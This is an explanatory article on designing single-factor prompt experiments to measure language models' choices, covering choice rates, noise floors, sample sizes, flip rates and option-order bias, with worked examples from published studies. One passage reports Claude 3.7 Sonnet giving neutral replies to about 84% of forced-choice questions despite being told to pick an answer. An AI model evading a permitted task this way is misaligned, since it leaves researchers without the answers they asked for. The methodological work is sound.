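# Changing one factor at a time in preference tests for language models

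## What is a single-factor comparison, and why change only one thing?

A single-factor comparison is a small experiment on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher writes a decision, has the model make it many times, changes one feature of the decision and runs it again. An investment question might read:

> You have $10,000 of your own money to invest for one year. Option A pays a certain $400. Option B has a 50% chance of paying $1,000 and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Choose A or B.

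The second version changes "your own money" to "a client's money" and keeps every other word the same. Suppose the model picks the gamble in 70 of 100 runs of the first version and 55 of 100 runs of the second. Then the new phrase probably made the model gamble less often. Neither version could show this alone, because a rate of 70% might reflect a taste for risk, simple arithmetic (the gamble is worth $500 on average) or a habit of picking whichever option comes last. These would affect both versions equally.

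### Choice rates and the shift

A language model replies to a prompt, the text a user gives it, by producing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study of repeated multiple-choice questions, explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. At a temperature of one, a model that gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4 will answer "B" in about four runs out of ten.

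In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to how servers process many users' prompts together in batches. Batch size varies with demand, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the total, and sometimes the token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between identical runs of four fairly small models. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. The close decisions that preference tests tend to be about are therefore the least repeatable.

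One answer is weak evidence of a model's preference, so researchers collect many. They usually make the question a forced choice, in which the prompt allows only two answers. A program can then count the replies without anyone interpreting prose, but the model can't answer "it depends". An option's choice rate is the share of runs in which the model picks it.

The factor is the feature that the researcher changes on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. In the investment question, the factor is who owns the money, and its two levels are the decision-maker and a client. The cue is the wording that signals the level to the model. The cue in this question states the level directly, but in other tests it only implies it, as when a first name suggests a person's gender.

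Call one level 0 and the other level 1. Let p₀ and p₁ be the choice rates of the same option at each level, with the rest of the text fixed. The shift is the difference between them:

shift = p₁ − p₀

If "your own money" is level 0 and the researcher counts choices of the gamble, the shift in the example is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, a fall of 15 percentage points. The sign depends on which level is numbered 0 and which option is counted, so a report has to state both. It should also give the two rates, because a fall from 70% to 55% is the same shift as a fall from 20% to 5%, but the second removes three-quarters of the gamble choices. Both rates come from a limited number of runs, so a shift means little unless it exceeds the noise floor, which is how much the rate changes when the researcher reruns the same prompt.

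Economists distinguish between a stated preference, which is what someone says they favour in general, and a revealed preference, which is what their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models, changing one factor at a time in the concrete scenarios. When asked in general terms, a model might answer that an investor should take the same risks with a client's money as with their own. The 15-point fall would then be hard to reconcile with that stated principle, but the fall itself comes from comparing two concrete scenarios. Moving from a general question to a scenario changes nearly all the text at once, so a gap between stated and revealed preference cannot by itself show which feature of the scenario caused it.

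### Why the rest of the text stays fixed

If two prompts differ in one phrase, and the same model answers both under the same settings, then only the phrase or chance can account for a difference in the choice rates. Enough runs make chance an unlikely explanation. The difference can then be attributed to the phrase, but only if the rest of the text is identical. If a researcher also tidies up the instructions, that edit could have caused the difference instead. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which changing "Respond with one word only." to "Can you respond with one word only?" altered a model's moral judgements.

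Single-factor comparisons are harder to run on people than on language models. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. A patient at a given moment either takes the drug or does not, so only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed, a standard difficulty that *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes. Asking the same person twice does not solve this, because someone who has just decided about their own money will remember the answer when asked about the client's money. Experimenters therefore randomly assign each person to one version, so that the two groups are alike on average.

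A model can answer each version without seeing the other if each is sent in a new conversation, provided the software has no memory feature that passes earlier text along. Gu and colleagues call for a new conversation for every prompt when a researcher uses a chat website, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) gives a simple example of the procedure. The study classed each prompt as polite or non-polite, rewrote it into the opposite class, sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time, and compared the lengths of the two replies.

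Each run is a separate random draw, so a researcher can't see what a particular run would have produced under the other wording. But the researcher can estimate the choice rate under each wording as closely as the budget allows, and the shift is the difference between those two rates. All the runs still come from one model, however many there are. Lin warns against treating a thousand runs as a thousand participants, because that makes a result look far more precise and more general than it is. Differences outside the text can also spoil a comparison, for instance if the two versions run at different temperatures, or if the company silently updates the model after the first batch of runs.

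If two things change at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose the second version of the investment question mentions a client's money and also cuts the possible prize from $1,000 to $900, and the model chooses the gamble 40% of the time instead of 70%. The table gives four explanations for the drop, with the rates each implies for the two untested versions that make only one of these changes.

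| Explanation | Own money, $1,000 (run) | Client's money, $1,000 (not run) | Own money, $900 (not run) | Client's money, $900 (run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner matters | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Only the prize matters | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Each accounts for half | 70% | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Only the combination matters | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

All four fit the two observed rates, and more runs of the same two prompts would not distinguish them. An unchanged rate would be just as hard to interpret, since the client might have lowered it while some other edit raised it. This mistake also appears in published work. Lin describes a cultural psychology study by Li and Qi (2025) that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese subjects and English prompts to simulate American ones. Any difference between the groups could come from the cultural identity or from the language of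 the prompt.

### The résumé experiments

The method is older than language models. Social scientists have long used correspondence audits, in which they send fictitious applications to real employers or landlords and vary one detail of the applicant. They developed the technique because they were dissatisfied with audits that used actors, which had two problems that written applications avoid. A white actor and a Black actor never match in every respect an interviewer might notice, and both know what the study is testing.

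In 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a well-known American audit using 4,870 fictitious résumés in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. They then counted callbacks, meaning phone calls or e-mails inviting the applicant to an interview.

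Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, about 50% more often than the 6.45% for résumés with African-American-sounding names. With white-sounding names as level 0, the shift is −3.20 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 2,435 résumés on each side. Bertrand and Mullainathan compare the gap to the increase in callbacks from about eight more years of work experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. Between lower- and higher-quality résumés, the callback rate rose from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

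The résumés sent to any one employer had different work histories, layouts and cover letters, because an employer who saw the same career under two names would have become suspicious. The comparison holds because the researchers assigned the names at random, so across the whole sample the same kinds of résumé carried both kinds of name. They could not measure a single employer's choice rate, because each employer saw each application only once. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody, and the 3.20 points are an average over many employers, most of whom showed no difference. With a language model, the researcher can use copies that differ only in the factor being tested, and can run them often enough to measure the choice rate of one model on one scenario.

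### The words and what they stand for

Bertrand and Mullainathan write of racial differences throughout, but they concede in a footnote that their effects are technically about "the racial soundingness of names". They changed the names and hoped employers would infer race from them. To make that more likely, they picked names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but did not strike many respondents that way.

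The names could still have conveyed something else. An employer might take "Latoya" as a sign of a poor background and respond only to that. To check, the researchers looked up how many mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to social class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. In all four groups, they tended to receive fewer, though never strongly enough to rule out chance. The check makes the class explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because there were only about 70 to 200 résumés per name.

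A shift in a language model's choices can likewise be read as an effect of the changed words or of the attribute behind them. The experiment measures the effect of the words, which is enough for some purposes. A company that screens applicants with a model, for example, needs to know that changing a name changes the outcome, whatever the name suggests. The effect of the attribute is a larger claim, and Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compared to What?* why it does not follow automatically. A prompt can convey a patient's gender through a label, a pronoun or a name, and each has its own vocabulary and associations. An edit such as "male" to "female" is a definite change of text, but they call it a compound treatment because it changes the attribute together with a particular wording. Unless every wording produces the same change in the model's answers, "the effect of gender" has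 no single value.

Even the investment question has this problem. "A client's money" identifies the owner of the $10,000, but it also implies that the decision-maker is a professional adviser, with legal duties and a reputation to lose. A model that gambles less after reading it may be responding to any of these. One remedy, which Yang and colleagues take from the literature on causal inference, is to vary the wording and see whether the effect persists. The researcher could try "your sister's money", which removes the profession but keeps another owner, or "money that a customer entrusted to you", which keeps both. If only the versions that imply a profession lower the choice rate, ownership was the wrong name for the factor. A researcher who has tried only one wording can claim no more than Lin's recommended formula for such cases: "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output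 Y."

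## How are the variants written, and what did an early study find?

Gu and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 base prompts, which are general questions about a principle, such as whether pay should depend on how much an employee contributes. They also wrote 124 contextual variants, which are concrete scenarios with two options, each standing for one of the competing principles. They then measured the gap between the two sets of answers.

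### The prompts

The base prompts cover five categories. The moral prompts contrast utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, with deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The risk prompts contrast a certain outcome with a gamble. A third category covers equality and fairness, and a fourth covers reciprocity, meaning whether to repay good and bad treatment in kind. The fifth is miscellaneous and includes cooperation and environmental ethics.

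A general question is vaguer than a scenario, so its exact wording could easily sway the answer. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote ten paraphrases of each base prompt and asked all eleven versions. GPT-4.1 answered yes to ten of the eleven questions about pay, for example. For the scenarios, they adapted well-known experiments from economics and decision research and varied them in six ways:

- the size of the stakes, such as whether a swerving car would hit one person or two
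- social influence, such as a remark that most players chose the gamble
- role, such as whether "you" or another customer received the better free gift
- uncertainty, such as a certain collision that becomes a 50% chance of one
- gendered names, such as Peter and Kate
- wording, such as counting the people a treatment saves or the people who die

### Writing a pair

Most of the steps for writing a pair come from Gu and colleagues, and later studies have added checks. The researcher first chooses the principle to test and its rival. In the $10,000 investment question, risk neutrality means choosing the option with the highest average payoff, and risk aversion means accepting a lower average payoff for certainty.

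In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 2,880 prompts about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They started each scenario as an outline that recorded the decision, the possible benefit, the possible harm, the uncertain outcome and why the stakes were high. Fixed templates then turned each of the 240 outlines into 12 prompts. Everything except the factor came from the same outline, so it could not change between versions.

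Famous scenarios such as the trolley problem and the disease-outbreak question probably appear many times in a model's training data, so the model may repeat a textbook answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) addresses this by pairing each textbook task with an invented one that has the same structure, such as a fictional logistics failure in place of the outbreak.

Each option then has to represent only one principle. In the investment question, the certain $400 is the risk-averse choice. But the gamble, worth $500 on average, suits either a risk-neutral investor or one who enjoys risk. To tell those two apart, the gamble would have to be worth less on average than the sure payment. One prompt by Gu and colleagues offers $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The averages are equal, so risk neutrality favours neither option.

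The researcher can now change the factor, and a template makes unintended edits less likely. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of how different kinds of model handle risky choices, every prompt consists of a context, an instruction about how to answer, and the two options, so one block can change while the others stay the same. The starting level also needs thought, because a version that looks neutral may not be. Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt, one neutral, one that stressed success, and one that stressed failure. The neutral version still gave the probability of the good outcome, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary.

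A language model can edit hundreds of prompts quickly, but it can also make changes that weren't requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the replies of other language models. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies to change only one attribute, such as sentiment. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite would have mixed the effect of sentiment with the effect of cleaner text. They therefore had the model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original sentiment, then compared the two rewritten texts, which were both free of typing errors. This method works only if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions. For a prompt of four sentences, it is simpler to edit by hand.

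However the second version was made, the researcher compares the two texts word by word, preferably with a file-comparison program, because people miss small differences. For the investment question, the program should show "your own" replaced by "a client's" and nothing else. For the pair that Gu and colleagues wrote to change the decision-maker's gender, it would also show new names for both potential partners.

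The unchanged words need a second reading, because an edit can alter what they mean. "Option A pays a certain $400" plainly means that the decision-maker gains $400 when the money is their own. When the money is a client's, the sentence leaves open who gets the $400. Comparing the files would not reveal this, so Zhang and colleagues used both automated checks and human annotators. The automated checks confirmed, for instance, that the two probabilities in a pair added up to 100%. Two annotators then read all 240 scenarios for differences in facts, consequences, severity or tone. Any scenario that failed was revised and went through both checks again.

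Finally, the researcher runs each version many times, with a fresh session for every run. Temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, used to be one of the settings to hold constant, but some developers are phasing it out. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface rejects it. Researchers who can't reduce the randomness have to average over more runs.

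### Two measures of deviation

Gu and colleagues calculate two shares for each principle. The stated share is the fraction of the eleven general questions on which the model favours the principle. The revealed share is the fraction of scenarios in which the model picks the option that represents the principle. A neutral reply counts for neither side, and a principle with a stated share above one half is the dominant one.

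In their worked example, a model favours principle A on 9 of 11 general questions and in 5 of 10 scenarios. The absolute deviation is the distance between the two shares of the dominant principle:

|5/10 − 9/11| = |0.500 − 0.818| = 0.318

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how much one probability distribution differs from another. With s for a stated share and r for a revealed share, their version is:

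KL = r_A × log₁₀(r_A / (s_A + 0.001)) + r_B × log₁₀(r_B / (s_B + 0.001))

The 0.001 prevents a division by zero when a model never favours one of the principles in general terms. In the example, principle B has a stated share of 2/11, or 0.182, and a revealed share of 0.5:

0.5 × log₁₀(0.5 / 0.819) + 0.5 × log₁₀(0.5 / 0.183) = −0.107 + 0.218 = 0.111

Many studies use natural logarithms, which would give a divergence of 0.256 for the same answers. Published KL values can be compared only if they use the same logarithm base.

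### Results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash

For GPT-4.1, the share of answers favouring the dominant principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between general questions and scenarios, compared with about 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models differ more in average KL divergence, which was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives both measures by category.

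| Category | Base prompts | Contextual variants | GPT-4.1: absolute deviation | GPT-4.1: KL | Gemini 2.0 Flash: absolute deviation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 4 | 24 | 0.241 | 0.739 | 0.423 | 0.772 |
| Risk | 6 | 39 | 0.466 | 0.698 | 0.260 | 0.117 |
| Equality and fairness | 5 | 23 | 0.203 | 0.367 | 0.248 | 0.091 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 23 | 0.617 | 1.306 | 0.288 | 0.143 |
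| Miscellaneous | 4 | 15 | 0.321 | 0.458 | 0.632 | 1.233 |
| All | 23 | 124 | 0.371 | 0.697 | 0.355 | 0.424 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, although it was told to choose one of two answers. As a result, most categories had no dominant principle from which to measure a deviation. Gu and colleagues suggest that a "shallow alignment strategy" trained the model to avoid positions that might attract criticism, but they did not test this.

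Another possibility is that a model has no firm preference to state. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the replies were neutral. They used each model's remaining answers to rank the values, and compared this ranking with one based on the model's forced choices in scenarios. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when the abstract questions were forced choices too. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. The apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore depends heavily on which answers the test allows.

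Claude 3.7 Sonnet did choose sides in the scenarios. Gu and colleagues could still have compared its answers across variants, because that comparison doesn't require a stated preference.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4.1 for 14 January 2027. The results describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for their successors.

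### Why the averages do not measure a factor's effect

Both measures compare a general question with all of its scenarios pooled together, so an average deviation of 0.371 is not the effect of changing one feature of a scenario. The table shows how little this comparison reveals about any one factor. It assumes a stated share of 9/11 for principle A, as in the worked example, and ten scenarios that form five single-factor pairs.

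| Choices in the five pairs | Average shift towards A | Revealed share of A | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in both versions of every pair | 0 | 0% | 0.818 |
| A in the first version and B in the second, in every pair | −1 | 50% | 0.318 |
| A throughout two pairs, B throughout two pairs, and one pair that goes from A to B | −0.2 | 50% | 0.318 |

The deviation is largest in the top row, where the factor has no effect. It is the same in the other two rows, although the factor changes the answer in all five pairs in one row and in only one pair in the other. Only comparing each variant with its partner gives an estimate of the factor's effect.

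General questions and scenarios also differ in ways unrelated to principles. Most of the base prompts ask for yes or no, while the scenarios ask for A or B. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models across nine tasks and three languages and found that putting questions into yes/no form changed the answers significantly. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards yes and others towards no. Paraphrasing does not remove such a lean if "yes" always means the same thing, and in all eleven questions about pay it means support for pay by contribution.

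Some base prompts are about what people generally do, while the matching scenario has the model choose as a particular person. The model's two answers could therefore differ without contradicting each other. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, defends forced choices but objects to prompts that tell the model it is a person with a given appearance and salary.

Gu and colleagues treat absolute deviation as a measure of surface behaviour and read GPT-4.1's higher KL divergence as a sign of "deeper" changes in its internal decision principles. But both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers, which don't show how the model reached them. KL divergence gives much more weight to cases where the stated share is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 10 of the 11 general questions about pay. If it had then split evenly over ten scenarios, the absolute deviation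 would be 0.409 and the KL divergence 0.238. If it had answered yes to all 11 questions and given the same scenario answers, the absolute deviation would be 0.500 and the KL divergence 1.199, about five times as large.

The constant of 0.001 also caps the divergence. If a model never favours a principle in general terms but follows it in every scenario, the divergence reaches its maximum of log₁₀(1/0.001) = 3. GPT-4.1 has a value of exactly 3.000 on one reciprocity question, which would have been 4 with a constant of 0.0001. This question and a risk question with a value of 2.514 account for about 80% of the difference between the two models' averages. Without them, the averages are 0.50 and 0.44. GPT-4.1 has the higher divergence on 14 of the 23 questions, a split that chance could easily produce.

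Gemini 2.0 Flash's absolute deviation of 0.312 and KL divergence of 0.000 on a risk question look inconsistent, because the KL divergence between two complete distributions is zero only if they are the same. Neutral replies might explain this, since they make the shares add up to less than one, or the table might contain an error.

Gu and colleagues do not report running any scenario more than once, and their figures are consistent with a single answer to each. For example, the formula gives their value of 2.514 if GPT-4.1 always favoured one principle in general terms, then answered seven scenarios once each, choosing the rival principle in six and giving a neutral reply in one. Each base prompt has only about five scenarios, so one different answer would typically move a revealed share by about 19 percentage points.

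Single answers are a bigger problem for comparing variants, because measuring a shift requires choice rates, which single answers don't provide. If a model picks an option in 60% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 48% of the time. The examples in which GPT-4.1 changed its answer after a small edit are good candidates for repeated testing, but on their own they don't show that the edit caused the change. Gu and colleagues present the study as an early investigation with a limited set of handwritten prompts, and its design could support repeated testing.

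### A checklist for writing a pair

1. Before any runs, write down the two principles and which option stands for which. Look for a third principle that would also favour one of the options.
2. Name the factor and its two levels, and note what the changed words should convey to the model.
3. Copy the first version and edit the copy. Retyping it invites accidental changes.
4. Run a file comparison on the exact text that the software will send, including any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Look for stray spaces, punctuation and capital letters as well as words.
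5. Check the numbers, the order and labels of the options, and the answer instruction separately. They should match unless one of them is the factor.
6. Check the grammar around the edit. A new name may require new pronouns, and these become part of the cue.
7. Record how many words changed and how much longer or shorter the text became. Yang and colleagues match their control edits to the size of the edit under test, which is impossible without this figure.
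8. Reread the unchanged sentences with the new words in place. Ask who gains, who bears the loss and who is responsible in each version.
9. Give both versions to someone who does not know the purpose of the test, and ask for every difference in meaning.
10. Alternate between the two versions during the runs, so that an unannounced model update affects both equally. Record the full model name, the date and the settings.
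11. Keep every reply, including refusals and neutral answers, and decide in advance how to count them.

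## How large must a shift be before it counts?

A shift counts when it is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce, and this threshold depends mainly on the number of runs. With a single run of each version, no shift is large enough. When choice rates are near 50%, the threshold is about 14 percentage points with 100 runs of each version and about 4 points with 1,000.

Suppose a model's true rates of choosing the gamble in the investment question are 70% for "your own money" and 55% for "a client's money". If the researcher runs each version once, there is a 52% chance that the two answers will match and the researcher will see no effect. The chance of a change from the gamble to the certain $400 is 31.5%, and the chance of a change the other way is 16.5%, so about a third of observed changes would point in the wrong direction.

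The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the whole test. For a shift based on n runs of each version, it is:

SE = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With 100 runs of each version and observed rates of 70% and 55%, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 1.7 points to one of 28.3. The interval excludes zero, so the new phrase probably had an effect, but that effect could be trivial or very large.

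### How many runs a test needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real shift of a given size four times in five. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a simple rule for this: the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, the researcher sets 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.10 and solves for n:

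n = 2.8² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10² ≈ 385 runs of each version

The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| True choice rates | Runs of each version for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,561 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many runs. A 10-point shift is easier to detect near 0% or 100%, where the model's answers vary less. Reaching 90% power takes about 515 runs instead of 385. The 100 runs in the investment example are too few by this standard, since they would detect a real fall from 70% to 55% only about 60% of the time.

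### Flip rates and the noise floor

Many studies, especially of fairness, report a flip rate instead of a shift. They run each version once on many cases and count how often the two answers differ. But answers can also differ between two runs of the same prompt. If a model picks an option with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two runs picks it is 2p(1 − p), which is the noise floor for a flip rate.

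Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how the noise floor and a real shift combine. One run of each version gives different answers with probability:

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

The average of the two versions' noise floors is:

½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁, which is (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore:

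expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + shift²

| Choice rates | Noise floors | Average floor | Shift² | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.18 and 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Because the shift is squared, a small one barely changes the flip rate. In the second row, a real effect of 10 points raises the flip rate from 49% to 50%. Detecting that increase would take nearly 20,000 pairs of runs, even if the researcher knew the floor exactly. Comparing the two choice rates directly takes 385 runs of each version.

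A flip rate at or below the noise floor is not evidence that a factor has no effect. If the researcher measured the floor on only one version, an effect can even bring the flip rate below it. Suppose the original version has a choice rate of 0.30 and the edited version 0.10. The flip rate is 0.34, well below the original's floor of 0.42, although the edit cut the choice rate by two-thirds.

### How often models disagree with themselves

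Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often AI agents give different answers when nothing has changed. The agents made a series of decisions about fictional patients, such as whether to admit them to hospital. The researchers ran sixteen cases ten times each and scored six yes/no decisions per case. In August 2026, the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of paired runs.

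That average combines very different rates, such as 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of the disagreement may be due to the vague question. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same answer in all ten runs, so the other 21 produced all the disagreement. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, which were the two smallest models of known size. These differences make a floor measured on one model or decision a poor guide to another.

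In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Running the same description twice changed 5 of 24. Without that repeat, a researcher could easily have mistaken the 6 changes for evidence of bias. The pilot was flawed because one step of the comparison prompt was worded differently.

Setting the temperature to zero eliminated inconsistent answers to repeated comparisons in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer. In the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, it cut the rate of inconsistent answers from 23.8% to 2.7%. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, which was hosted by an outside company, still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature zero.

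Lowering the temperature to reduce noise changes what the test measures, even where it works. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just for that purpose. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable answer, so a shift in choice rate from 45% to 55% looks like a complete reversal (0% to 100%), and a shift from 55% to 95% looks like no effect (100% both times). If the model answers in one token without reasoning first, and its provider reveals the token probabilities, Miller recommends using those instead of sampled answers.

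Majority voting has a similar drawback. Taking the most common answer from five runs cut the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). But voting also pushes rates away from 50%. On the investment question, rates of 70% and 55% would become about 84% and 59%, so a 15-point shift would look like a 24-point shift.

### Testing for direction

A flip rate ignores which way the answers changed. McNemar's test uses that information. Suppose a researcher writes 100 different investment scenarios and runs each one once in both versions:

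| | Client's money: gamble | Client's money: certain payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Own money: gamble** | 46 | 18 |
| **Own money: certain payment** | 6 | 30 |

The test ignores the 76 scenarios in which the answer stayed the same. If the factor has no effect, each of the other 24 is equally likely to have changed in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then happen by chance only 2.3% of the time, so the client's money probably made the model more cautious. A split of 12 to 12 would give the same flip rate of 24% but no evidence of a consistent effect. At least six answers have to change for the probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold, even if all of them change the same way.

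McNemar's test suits experiments with many scenarios and one run of each version per scenario. When a researcher runs a single scenario many times, no run of one version corresponds to a particular run of the other, so the researcher can compare the two versions' choice rates instead.

McNemar's test can also miss effects that cancel out across cases. In a simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a factor raised the choice rate by 10 points in every case. The test detected the effect 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When the factor instead raised the rate in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test found an effect only 5% of the time with 300 cases, although the flip rate was almost the same. Finding such effects requires repeated runs of each scenario.

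### Comparing more than two levels

A researcher who tests six names instead of two might report the gap between the highest and lowest groups. That gap tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the groups don't differ. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that they had not accounted for this in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*.

The study used fictional profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients. Each profile came in six copies that differed only in the name, which signalled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The study's own check found that the names also signalled social class. Each model gave a yes/no decision and a score under several sets of instructions, such as to decide directly, to reason step by step, or to imagine a debate between two reviewers. The study collected 7,909 decisions from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B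 in June and August 2026.

The draft divided the range of scores across the six names by the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The result, about 2.4, looked like substantial bias but was close to what chance alone would produce. Six random draws from the same normal distribution have an average range of 2.53 standard deviations, and two draws differ by 1.13 on average, so the ratio of these averages is 2.25 without any bias.

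Yes/no decisions have the same problem. If a model has a 10% chance of approving each person, two runs disagree 18% of the time. Six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

The correction compares the range across six names with the range noise would produce across six runs. Of 40 results, 32 exceeded the uncorrected noise level but only 10 the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from a model that varied so little between runs that almost any difference looked large by comparison.

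Morla and colleagues also tested whether the same groups consistently scored higher. They shuffled the group labels at random within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages were at least as far apart as the real ones. The two methods disagreed on six of the 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions in the main analysis. Two had a range larger than noise but no consistent order among the groups. The other four, all in hiring, had a consistent order but a range no larger than noise. In all four, names that suggested a white man scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. A small effect that recurs across profiles can be detectable in the group averages even if it is too small to detect in any one profile.

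The yes/no decisions differed little between groups. Replacing a white male name with one from another group flipped at most 20.8% of decisions in any of the 34 combinations. US regulators treat it as a warning sign in hiring when the lowest group's approval rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, and this happened in only one combination. In that case, Claude Sonnet, when told to decide directly, advanced 50.0% of candidates with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. The test used only 24 job profiles and five names per group, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would treat real applicants.

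### Option order and labels

Models often favour an option because of its label or position. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed most of LLaMa2-7B-chat's apparent moral preferences. With the new labels, it chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

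These preferences appeared because the earlier study had not balanced its options. Choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in about 75% of the scenarios that varied the number of people, and it saved pets rather than humans about as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour both larger groups and pets.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested more models. The share of answers that changed with the labels still ranged from 19.8% for LLaMa-3.1-70B-Instruct to 53.2% for LLaMa2-7B-chat. The temperature was 0.6, so some of these answers would have changed on a rerun even with the same labels.

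*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes a disagreement among researchers about whether models respond mainly to an option's label or to its position. Changing the two separately helps to distinguish the effects. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, swapping only the labels changed about 10% of answers, but swapping the scenarios while leaving the labels in place changed 78%. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label. If they counted changes by scenario, a preference for a position fits better, because a model that always picks the second option keeps the same scenario when the labels swap and changes it when the scenarios swap.

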